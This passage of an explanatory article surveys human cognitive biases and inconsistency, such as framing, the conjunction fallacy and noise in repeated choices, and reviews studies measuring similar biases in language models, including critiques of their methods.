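# Human reasoning biases and inconsistency as baselines for judging AI reasoning

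## Bias, noise and conformity in human reasoning

People often break the rules of logic and probability when they reason, and they often answer the same question differently on different days. Psychologists and economists have measured both tendencies since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow their tasks and results to judge whether a machine reasons well, reasons as people do, or counts as generally intelligent. Such comparisons need a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task given to the AI system.

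Judging reasoning also requires a *norm*, the standard by which an answer counts as correct or rational. Logic and probability theory supply norms, and so does the requirement that a person's preferences be consistent. A single answer can violate logic, but only a combination of answers can show that preferences are inconsistent. For example, a person can reasonably prefer a certain £10 to a gamble on £25, or the gamble to the £10, but not both under the same conditions. An *inconsistency* is a set of answers that cannot all be right, given either to one question asked twice or to logically linked questions. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from a norm in a predictable direction.

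### Framing, Linda and the four cards

The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants must choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two versions describe the same outcomes, yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain option, against 22 per cent of the second. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) calls the relevant norm descriptive invariance, which means that a choice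 should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person reads.

The psychologist David Mandel objected that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the two descriptions are not equivalent and switching choices is sensible. Mandel added the word "exactly" and got a smaller gap, 59 against 43 per cent, but with only about 38 people in each condition. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong framing effect. They also report classroom data from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, whose materials use the word "exactly". Among 250 students over two years, 63 per cent chose to save 200 for certain and 25 per cent chose to let 400 die for certain.

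This design cannot show that any individual made a mistake, since each student sees only one wording and either choice is defensible. But the gap between the groups implies that, leaving sampling error aside, at least 38 in every 100 of those students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects, including framing, on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. The framing effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 86 per cent of the samples. It was about half the size of the original effect.

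A single answer to the Linda problem can violate the rules of probability. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice. They then say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first ($P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$). Ranking the second higher is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman found in a 1983 experiment that 85 per cent of 142 students committed it. They proposed that people judge how well each description fits Linda and report that as a probability. Others have since built formal models of the error.

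How many people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the circumstances. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave 361 students in California a problem that tests for it. Some worked alone, and others could discuss it in pairs or threes before each wrote down an answer. Some received $4 if they answered correctly, and the rest received a flat $2 for taking part.

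| Share who committed the fallacy | Flat payment | $4 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Discussion helped, but less than it might have. If anyone who saw the right answer always convinced the others, a group of three would fail only when all three members missed it. With a 33 per cent individual error rate, that would happen $0.33^3$ of the time, or about 4 per cent, but the observed rate was 10 per cent. Some people must have given the wrong answer even though a partner had the right one, or abandoned the right answer themselves. Psychologists use the term *conformity* for changing one's answer towards the answer others have given, as many of Solomon Asch's participants did in the 1950s when a group unanimously misjudged the length of a line. We cannot tell from the Linda data how much conformity occurred in these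 groups.

The Wason selection task tests logic with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for example, D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other, and people must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether it holds for the four. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people pick D alone, or D and 3, though no letter behind the 3 could break the rule.

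Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments. Counting only the four standard selections that the studies report, people chose the correct pair 19 per cent of the time with abstract rules like this one, and 64 per cent of the time with rules about permission, such as one that allows only people over 19 to drink beer. The 19 per cent figure overstates how well people do, because it leaves out everyone who chose some other combination of cards. In one large experiment, about 6 per cent of all 351 participants chose the correct pair, compared with about 9 per cent of those who made a standard selection.

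### Bias and noise

All three tasks reveal errors that lean one way. *Noise* is something else: unsystematic variation between judgements that should be the same. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein build their book *Noise* (2021) on a standard piece of statistics that shows how the two combine:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias here is the average judgement minus the true value, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. This is because each error is the sum of the bias and the judgement's deviation from the average judgement. Squaring that sum also produces a cross-term, but it averages to zero across all the judgements because deviations from an average add up to zero.

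In a hypothetical example, an estate agent values a £100,000 house five times, forgetting each earlier answer. The valuations are 104, 108, 110, 112 and 116 thousand pounds. Their average is 110, so the bias is 10. The deviations from that average are −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6. Their squares average 16, so the noise is the square root of 16, or 4. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the squared noise, or 100 + 16 = 116. Squaring the five errors (4, 8, 10, 12 and 16) and averaging the results also gives 116.

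A rival agent gives valuations of 85, 95, 100, 105 and 115. This agent has no bias and a noise of 10, for a mean squared error of 100. The two agents' total errors are about equal, but they need different remedies. Averaging the rival's five valuations gives the right price, while averaging the first agent's leaves the whole £10,000 bias. A researcher who has only one answer from each agent cannot tell whether an error comes from bias or noise.

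### Asking the same person twice

The formula needs a true value. Where there is none, as with preferences, researchers can still repeat a question and count how often the answer changes. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) gave participants the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, cite this experiment among several as evidence that people commonly switch on 15 to 30 per cent of repeated choices.

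An earlier experiment that Loomes and colleagues describe is evidence against carelessness as the explanation for the switching. Ninety-two people faced the same 45 choices between two gambles twice. In 40 of the choices, each gamble had some advantage over the other, and people changed their answer in 676 of 3,680 cases (18.4 per cent). In the other five, one gamble was plainly better, usually because it offered a slightly higher chance of the best prize and a slightly lower chance of the worst. People took the worse gamble in 13 of 920 cases (under 1.5 per cent).

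Those figures are evidence about what noise is. On one common model, a person attaches a fixed value $V$ to each gamble but perceives it with a random error $\varepsilon$, and so picks gamble G over gamble H whenever $V_G + \varepsilon_G > V_H + \varepsilon_H$. The plainly better gambles were only slightly better, so on this model people should often have missed the difference, but they hardly ever did. The result fits better with a rival model in which a person's preferences change with their state of mind, which is bolder on some occasions and more cautious on others. People prefer the plainly better gamble in every state, and their preferences vary only in the hard cases. The question is not settled, because the random-error model could also explain the result if people rule out obviously inferior options before weighing the rest. In their own experiment, Loomes and colleagues found bias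 as well as noise in the same people, whose choices systematically violated transitivity (the norm that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) in ways that no account of random error could explain.

Practice reduces noise in people's choices but does not necessarily bring them closer to a norm. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed each participant 50 pairs of gambles four times in one session. They excluded 11 people who did not reliably pick the obviously better gambles. The remaining 155, who were evidently paying attention, made the same choice in 80.7 per cent of all comparisons between repetitions. Keeping the questions in the same order made no difference. Choices grew more consistent as the session went on, but they came no closer to maximising expected value, the average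 payoff weighted by probability. Participants seem instead to have settled into simple rules of thumb.

Experts' own judgments also vary from one occasion to the next, even where a right answer exists. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite judges at a large American wine competition who tasted the same wines twice and gave identical scores to only 18 per cent of them. They also cite software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and whose estimates differed by 71 per cent on average.

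Noise can also make stable preferences look inconsistent when a researcher looks only at group totals. Suppose that 40 per cent of people always favour a safe option over a risky one, whether they choose between the two directly or state what each is worth to them. The other 60 per cent prefer the risky option, but because of noise they favour it 51 per cent of the time when they choose directly and 99 per cent of the time when they state values. The safe option is then favoured in 69 per cent of direct choices but only 41 per cent of stated valuations, so the majority changes even though nobody's underlying preference does. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that, even under its strongest assumptions, half of all conceivable pairs of group results are compatible with stable preferences plus noise. Data on the same individuals under both methods allow a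 sharper test, and in those data the choices often do look inconsistent with stable preferences.

### Do the errors show irrationality?

*Competence* is what a reasoner can do, and *performance* is what the reasoner does on a given occasion under given conditions. The distinction comes from linguistics, where a fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Similarly, on the Linda problem, a $4 reward cut the error rate among people working alone from 58 to 33 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the unpaid participants could presumably have found the answer but did not. It is less clear what the remaining third lacked.

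In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could reveal a defect in human reasoning competence. Cohen held that norms of reasoning come only from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, organised into a coherent system, and that a theory of reasoning competence must start from the same intuitions. The norms and the theory must therefore agree, so any apparent error an experimenter finds must reflect a lapse of performance, a gap in education or a norm that does not apply to the case. The argument depends on people's intuitions favouring the norm once they reflect, but in the Linda problem they do not reliably do so. In a follow-up to the original experiment, students read the arguments for both answers side by side, and 65 per cent found the invalid argument more convincing.

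Keith Stanovich and Richard West also argued against the idea that reasoning errors are mere lapses. If errors were random slips of attention, failing one problem would do little to predict failure on the next. In work they summarised in 2000, they found that people who gave the standard answer on one reasoning task tended to give it on others, and that on many tasks these people also scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. They took this as some evidence that the experimenters' norms were right. On a few tasks the link with ability was missing or reversed, and they accepted that the norm might be wrong for those tasks.

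Gerd Gigerenzer objects to the tests because a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that fails on an artificial puzzle may work well in the environment where people use it. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of a group in Chicago answered correctly, as did every student in a group in Munich. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and guessed that the city they recognised was larger. Gigerenzer also argues that people handle frequencies better than the probability of a single event. Data from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, which Charness and colleagues cite, fit that claim. More than 80 per cent of students committed the conjunction fallacy when asked about probability, compared with 20 per cent when asked about relative frequency.

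Part of that improvement may come from removing an ambiguity, since some readers could take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Leung, Wong and colleagues tested this explanation on 1,032 people in a preregistered replication, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. They replicated the Linda effect and found no support for ambiguity as its cause. The errors are therefore real and too regular to dismiss as slips. But their rate varies, and Gigerenzer is right that a rate measured in one laboratory format is weak evidence about reasoning elsewhere.

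### What a human baseline is for

Researchers who use human performance on a task as a target for an AI system have to specify which people and under what conditions. On the Linda problem, the human level could be 15 per cent correct (students in 1983, alone and without a reward) or 90 per cent (students in paid groups of three). A system that scored 60 per cent would be above the first level and far below the second.

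A test of whether a system reasons as people do should check for the same pattern of errors, so a perfect score counts against the system. On the selection task, a humanlike reasoner should do far better with the drinking rule than with letters and numbers, where its error should be picking D and 3. It should also choose cards in the combinations people choose. In the experiment with 351 participants, Ragni and colleagues found that people's selections were more predictable than they would be if people decided about each card separately. None of 10,000 simulated experiments with independent choices produced selections as predictable as the real ones. Noise limits how close a match it is reasonable to expect. People repeat their own choices between gambles about four times in five, so a system that agrees with a person that often predicts their choices about as well as their own earlier answers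 do.

A human baseline can also help check whether a test is fair. If capable, motivated people fail an item, the instructions may be unclear or the norm open to dispute. Researchers can investigate by changing the suspect feature and testing people again. The framing effect persisted when researchers added "exactly" to the disease problem. When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single" from the description of Linda, the error rate among unpaid students working alone fell from 58 to 36 per cent.

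## Decision biases in language models: anchoring, framing and loss aversion

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in answering questions. Most tests of cognitive bias are a short text followed by a question, so they are easy to give to a chatbot. In the human framing experiments, each person saw only one wording. But a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it both wordings, many times each, and measure how far its answers shift.

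### Early results

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested OpenAI's model on 12 classic problems. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. In the Linda problem, for instance, it rated Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. On the selection task, it picked the right two cards, which most people fail to do.

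These results did not hold when the problems were changed slightly. When Binz and Schulz listed the same four cards in a different order, GPT-3 chose a wrong pair. They also described a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent blue, and asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20 per cent, which no familiar human bias would predict.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared ten OpenAI models with 455 people on 150 short arithmetic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave, and the question is how long it took to fill half of it. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

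| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003 version) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The oldest and smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because most of their answers were evasive or garbled. As models improved, they made this human-like error more often, eventually more often than people do, but the error rate then dropped with ChatGPT. ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, but that explains only part of its improvement. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4 still solved 88 per cent of the puzzles.

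Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* that most of the wrong answers language models gave to classic problems were not caused by the bias the problem was meant to expose. Human-like biased answers were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up 21.7 per cent of responses.

### Contamination of the classic tests

By 2026 the classic errors had largely disappeared. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated the classic tests and report in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* that the latest commercial models no longer made these errors. But *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* found exceptions when comparing ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini with a human control group in three languages. The models did better than people on the selection task in all but one condition,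 but they still showed signs of the *availability heuristic* (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) in questions about word frequency.

The improvement is hard to interpret because of *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data contains a test item or a close copy of it. Textbooks, articles and web pages have repeated the Linda problem and its solution for decades. A model may answer it correctly because it can reason about probability, or because it has learned which answer goes with that story. Contamination can also produce errors, since the same texts describe the wrong answers that people give. Binz and Schulz warned in 2022 that their problems were probably in GPT-3's training data.

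New items help only if more than their wording is new. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote all their puzzles from scratch but based them on three templates, and they showed that a model needs little exposure to a template to improve on it. On one template, the GPT-3 version in the table went from 2 per cent correct to 92 per cent after two solved examples.

Avena and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity by disguising well-known probability puzzles in new stories. With one exception, the models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, but their scores fell by more than 20 per cent on average on the disguised versions.

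One of the disguised versions also changed the correct answer. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the one that hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants a particular sheep, which a billionaire has lost and will pay to recover. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

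There are three cases to consider, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

- If the first choice hid the billionaire's sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. This case keeps its full probability of 1/3.
- If the first choice hid the car, the host picked between the two sheep and showed the ordinary one half the time, which leaves 1/6.
- If the first choice hid the ordinary sheep, the host would have revealed the billionaire's, and that did not happen.

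The first case is twice as likely as the second, so staying wins two times in three. Several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

The models' average accuracy was 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems and 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning turned on had the best score on the counterintuitive set, 0.84. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. A disguised puzzle can be harder to follow than the original, and Avena and colleagues report no human scores that would show whether people find it harder. But some of the stronger models recognised the source puzzle despite the disguise, so the gap may understate how much familiarity helps.

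### A bias score with a direction

A model is less likely to give a memorised answer when a test compares its responses to two versions of a new scenario. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. For each of 30 biases, they wrote a control template and a treatment template with a change that should trigger the bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o then filled in the details for 200 management scenarios.

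Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for a set of biases, including *anchoring*, in which a number influences a later estimate even when it carries no information. In the anchoring test, a marketing manager is deciding how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, and the model picks one of 11 options from 0 to 100 per cent. The treatment version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. On average, the models showed anchoring, framing and loss aversion in the same direction as humans, as they did for most of the other biases.

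Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, drew 30 of these paired vignettes, five for each of six biases. Anchoring, framing and availability were three of them. The others were *loss aversion* (giving a loss more weight than an equal gain), *escalation of commitment* (sticking with a failing course of action) and *confirmation bias* (discounting evidence against what one already believes). Each model answered each version ten times, and Kraishan scored the shift between versions as

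$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the model's average option numbers in the control and treatment versions, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, chosen so that $s$ is positive when the model's answer moves in the direction the bias would move a person's. Suppose a model's average choice on an 11-point scale rises from 4 to 6. If people's answers would also rise, $k$ is +1 and the score is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. If people's answers would fall, $k$ is −1 and the score is −0.2. The absolute value $|s|$ measures how much the added feature shifts the model's average choice in either direction.

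The experiment tested 19 combinations of model and settings, covering seven models. It ran each of 65 prompts (30 control, 30 treatment and five extra for anchoring) ten times per combination, for a total of 12,350 calls.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Many psychologists trace biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. Kraishan tested whether something similar holds for *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The study compared results with and without reasoning in each of four model families: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan also capped the reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

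The token limits had little effect on how much the models reasoned. Claude averaged 437 tokens of reasoning under the 1,024-token limit and 620 under the 8,192-token limit. GPT-5.1 produced about 117 under every limit above zero. Reasoning could not be turned off in the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models, and they often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared the bias scores with the number of tokens each model actually produced.

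Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Averaged over the four families, bias as measured by $|s|$ was 0.031 higher with reasoning than without (95 per cent confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it within any model either. But the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. Only Claude offers a real comparison between no reasoning and several hundred tokens of it, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the result cannot be extended to systems that reason at much greater length. All seven models were also older than the best ones available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

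Other findings on anchoring are mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies, one of them on price negotiations, in which reasoning models showed weaker anchoring. It cites a third in which the stronger GPT models stayed anchored even after instructions to ignore the anchor.

Kraishan also tried a simpler remedy, telling the model to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average drop was only 0.015 from about 0.16, or roughly a tenth. Five items are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the instruction had no effect, all five would still move in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave three older models prompts designed to reduce bias, but the prompts made performance slightly worse on the judgement tests from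 Malberg and colleagues.

### Which way the biases lean

Kraishan's most surprising result concerns direction. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases with a positive average.

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
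| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

On an 11-option percentage scale, the anchoring score equals a shift of about 16 percentage points. Scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven models, meaning these biases were reversed. But with only five items per bias, only the framing reversal was statistically significant in Kraishan's test.

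In the disease problem, a model with a reversed framing effect would choose the gamble when outcomes are described as lives saved and the safe option when they are described as deaths. The wording still changes the choice, so the model breaks the same norm that people break. Suppose people score +0.3 on a framing test, one model scores −0.3 and another scores 0. Only the second model meets the norm. The first is as far from the norm as people are, and it predicts people's choices less well than the second does. An auditor who checked only for the human bias would pass the first model. Averaging can also hide bias, since a model that scores +0.3 on half the items and −0.3 on the other half averages zero.

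This reading does not fit the loss-aversion score. As Malberg and colleagues describe the test, the model chooses between a sure gain of $a$ and a gamble with an even chance of winning $\lambda a$ or losing $a$, where $\lambda$ is greater than 2. The control and treatment versions differ only in the order of the two options. A model that prefers the gamble both times therefore gets a strongly negative score, even though its choice is consistent and no irrelevant feature has influenced it.

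Kraishan suggests that such a model may simply be maximising expected value, but whether it is depends on $\lambda$. The gamble is worth $(\lambda a - a)/2$ on average, which exceeds the sure gain only when $\lambda$ is above 3. Between 2 and 3 the sure gain is worth more, so someone can choose it without being loss-averse. If the five items used different values of $\lambda$, that could be one reason their scores vary so much.

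A more serious doubt is whether Kraishan's scores have the correct signs. The usual form of Malberg and colleagues' score subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, then multiplies the result by $k$. Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order but describes applying the benchmark's $k$ as specified. Unless Kraishan also reversed the sign of $k$, human-like biases would have negative scores. Anchoring could be an exception, because a more general form of the benchmark's formula can measure how far each answer is from a reference value, such as the anchor.

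Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, and may have made the correction without describing it. Still, one positive score for anchoring and negative scores for almost everything else is roughly what a flipped sign would produce. Malberg and colleagues had found an average framing score of +0.41. Others can check, because Kraishan has released the data and code. The finding that reasoning does not shrink $|s|$ would hold even if the sign were flipped, but the reversals are weak evidence until someone rules out a flipped sign.

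Kraishan also did not test the vignettes on human participants. The "human direction" comes from earlier research that used other materials, so the vignettes have no human baseline of their own.

### Framing in newer tests

A test from November 2026 found framing effects in the same direction as in people. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios modelled on the disease problem: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model saw every scenario in both a gain and a loss wording, and answered without reasoning first. All six chose the safe option less often under the loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, where each wording went to a different group of people, the gap was 50 points.

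One of the six was a Qwen3 model, with a gap of 69 points. Kraishan's panel also contained a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning, and its framing score was negative. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, but it is another reason to check the signs.

Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read more about the two options before deciding. Seven cards gave details such as costs and side effects, and a model could open up to two, three or four of them. The gap was smaller in every model with two cards than with none. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so a smaller gap may mean that the model had found a better argument for choosing the safe option rather than that the wording mattered less.

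The researchers gave the same scenarios and cards to 198 students. Among decisions made after opening one card or none, the safe option was 19 points less popular in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. That figure is a poor baseline for the models because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and each topic came in only one wording, so the effect of wording can't be separated from the effects of order and topic.

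None of the six models used reasoning when answering, and reasoning may matter a good deal for framing. Chandramouli and Gernand describe an earlier 2026 experiment by Ge and colleagues on 20 models, in which the conversational models were sensitive to framing and the reasoning models were not. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models and found answers consistent with human biases in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models in that study were less affected by framing than the others but did not improve comparably on other biases. Set against Kraishan's five items, there is fair evidence that reasoning models are less sensitive to framing, but much less evidence that reasoning reduces bias in general.

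### People under mental load

The size of a human bias also depends on how much thought people can spare. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Some answered easy yes-or-no questions, for example about their taste in music. Others had a demanding conversation in which they compared several performers, each described in terms of the one before, and had to memorise details for later. Everyone was then given one version of a decision problem.

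Pilli and Nallur measured each bias with Cohen's $h$, which compares the proportions choosing an option in two groups:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The difference between 50 and 60 per cent gives an $h$ of about 0.2, and that between 50 and 83 per cent gives about 0.73. The maximum is $\pi$, which occurs when everyone in one group chooses the option and nobody in the other does.

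The researchers then gave language models each person's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision, and asked for that person's choice. GPT-4.1's results here come from the plainest version of the instructions, which did not mention bias.

| Problem | People, easy talk | People, demanding talk | GPT-4.1, easy talk | GPT-4.1, demanding talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: a version of the disease problem | 0.205 | 0.730 | 1.770 | 2.447 |
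| Framing: car or public transport, with or without an environmental message | 0.225 | 0.567 | 2.216 | 1.976 |
| Status quo bias: dividing a budget | 0.779 | 0.794 | 1.503 | 0.891 |

In people, both of these framing effects were larger after the demanding conversation. *Status quo bias*, a preference for whatever option is already in place, hardly changed. The conversation had no clear effect on a third kind of framing, which gave a restaurant's distance in miles or in minutes.

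The evidence that load strengthens framing is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Only 177 people faced the disease problem, or about 44 in each of four conditions. With two groups of that size, the standard error of $h$ is $\sqrt{1/44 + 1/44}$, or about 0.21, which is twice what the published confidence intervals imply. With the larger figure, the rise in $h$ from 0.205 to 0.730 is about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The effect is still plausible, because Pilli and Nallur cite earlier experiments in which load also increased framing.

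GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the direction of these biases but was far off on their size. Its $h$ of 2.447 corresponds to a split of 97 against 3 per cent. It also predicted that the environmental message would have a weaker effect after the demanding conversation, but people showed a stronger one. Under the same plain instructions, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether people would show a significant bias in nine of 12 cases, while the newer GPT-5 did so in only four. These are predictions about people's choices, so they do not show how either model would choose.

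Whether a model looks more or less biased than people depends on which people it is compared with. A model with a framing effect of 0.5 on the disease problem would look more biased than people who had just had an easy conversation, and less biased than people who had just had a demanding one.

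## Where a model's human-like biases come from

Language models can anchor on an irrelevant number or change their choice with the wording, as people do, but this does not prove that the errors have the same cause. A model may have copied the error from people or developed it independently, just as when two students give the same wrong answer, one may have copied from the other or both may have made the same mistake separately.

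*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces such biases to three sources. The first is *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, which uses a huge body of mostly human text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in that text, which would include people's common errors. The second is the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. The third is the model's architecture, the only one of the three that could give people and models the same bias for the same reason, because it may restrict how a model processes information much as limited memory and attention restrict people.

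### Copying what people do

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation by telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B how people had behaved and then asking the models to make their own choices. The first two of their four studies used invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one.

In the first study, some sessions began with a statement that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Anyone who makes that choice values a Tenit at more than 12/11 of a Tana, which is a real preference for Tenits. The second study switched the amounts, so the stated preference was for 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Even someone who values the currencies equally would make that choice. Other sessions reversed the roles of the two currencies.

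The models then chose between a lottery, with equal chances of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas, and a fixed sum in one currency. In the first study they took the fixed sum more often when it came in the currency people preferred. The currency affected the choice in 37.5 per cent of sessions when the fixed sum was 10, equal to the lottery's expected payoff, and in 17 per cent even when it was 5, half that payoff. The effect was about as large in the second study, and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people liked the chosen currency better. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without working out what it reveals about preferences.

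That inference was less illogical than it looks. The prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", and in its last example people chose 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, so a Tana must be worth less than 413/407, or about 1.015, Tenits to them. If people do value the currencies differently, then either they prefer Tenits or they prefer Tanas by less than 1.5 per cent, and the first is the more natural reading. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not ask human participants the same questions, and people might have read them the same way. Still, the models adopted other people's preference rather than just describing it, even at a cost.

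The other two studies concerned loss aversion, measured by $\lambda$, which is how many times as heavily a loss counts as an equal gain. A $\lambda$ of 1 means no loss aversion. The models read about an invented experiment on coin-toss gambles, then decided which of the gambles to accept. GPT-4o's average $\lambda$ was about 1.24 when the experiment's participants were loss-averse and 1.07 when they favoured gains. Qwen's averages were 1.74 and about 0.93. The number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made no significant difference.

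In the last study, the models first read the abstract of one of three reviews of research on loss aversion. After reading one that estimated people's $\lambda$ at 1.96, GPT-4o had a $\lambda$ of 1.79. After reading one that Yechiam co-wrote, which estimated it at 1.07, GPT-4o had a $\lambda$ of 1.04. Qwen's $\lambda$ shifted in the same direction, but only between 1.17 and 1.05. The papers describe loss aversion as a bias, so Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy by teaching the bias to models.

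The experiment is weak evidence that models' existing biases came from descriptions of those biases in their training data. The prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided, which comes close to telling them to copy. Reading a paper in a prompt also differs from learning from it in training. GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included many accounts of strong loss aversion, yet its $\lambda$ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no abstract. The studies show only that a description of a bias can change a model's next answers.

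### What later training adds

A pretrained model only continues text. To make it follow requests, developers usually train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, which is called *instruction tuning*. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found early evidence that this training can introduce or strengthen biases.

One of their tests was for the *certainty effect*, an excessive preference for certain outcomes. Suppose someone prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Many people choose this way. If $u$ is the value the person places on a sum, with $u(0) = 0$, and the person weights values by their probabilities, the first choice implies

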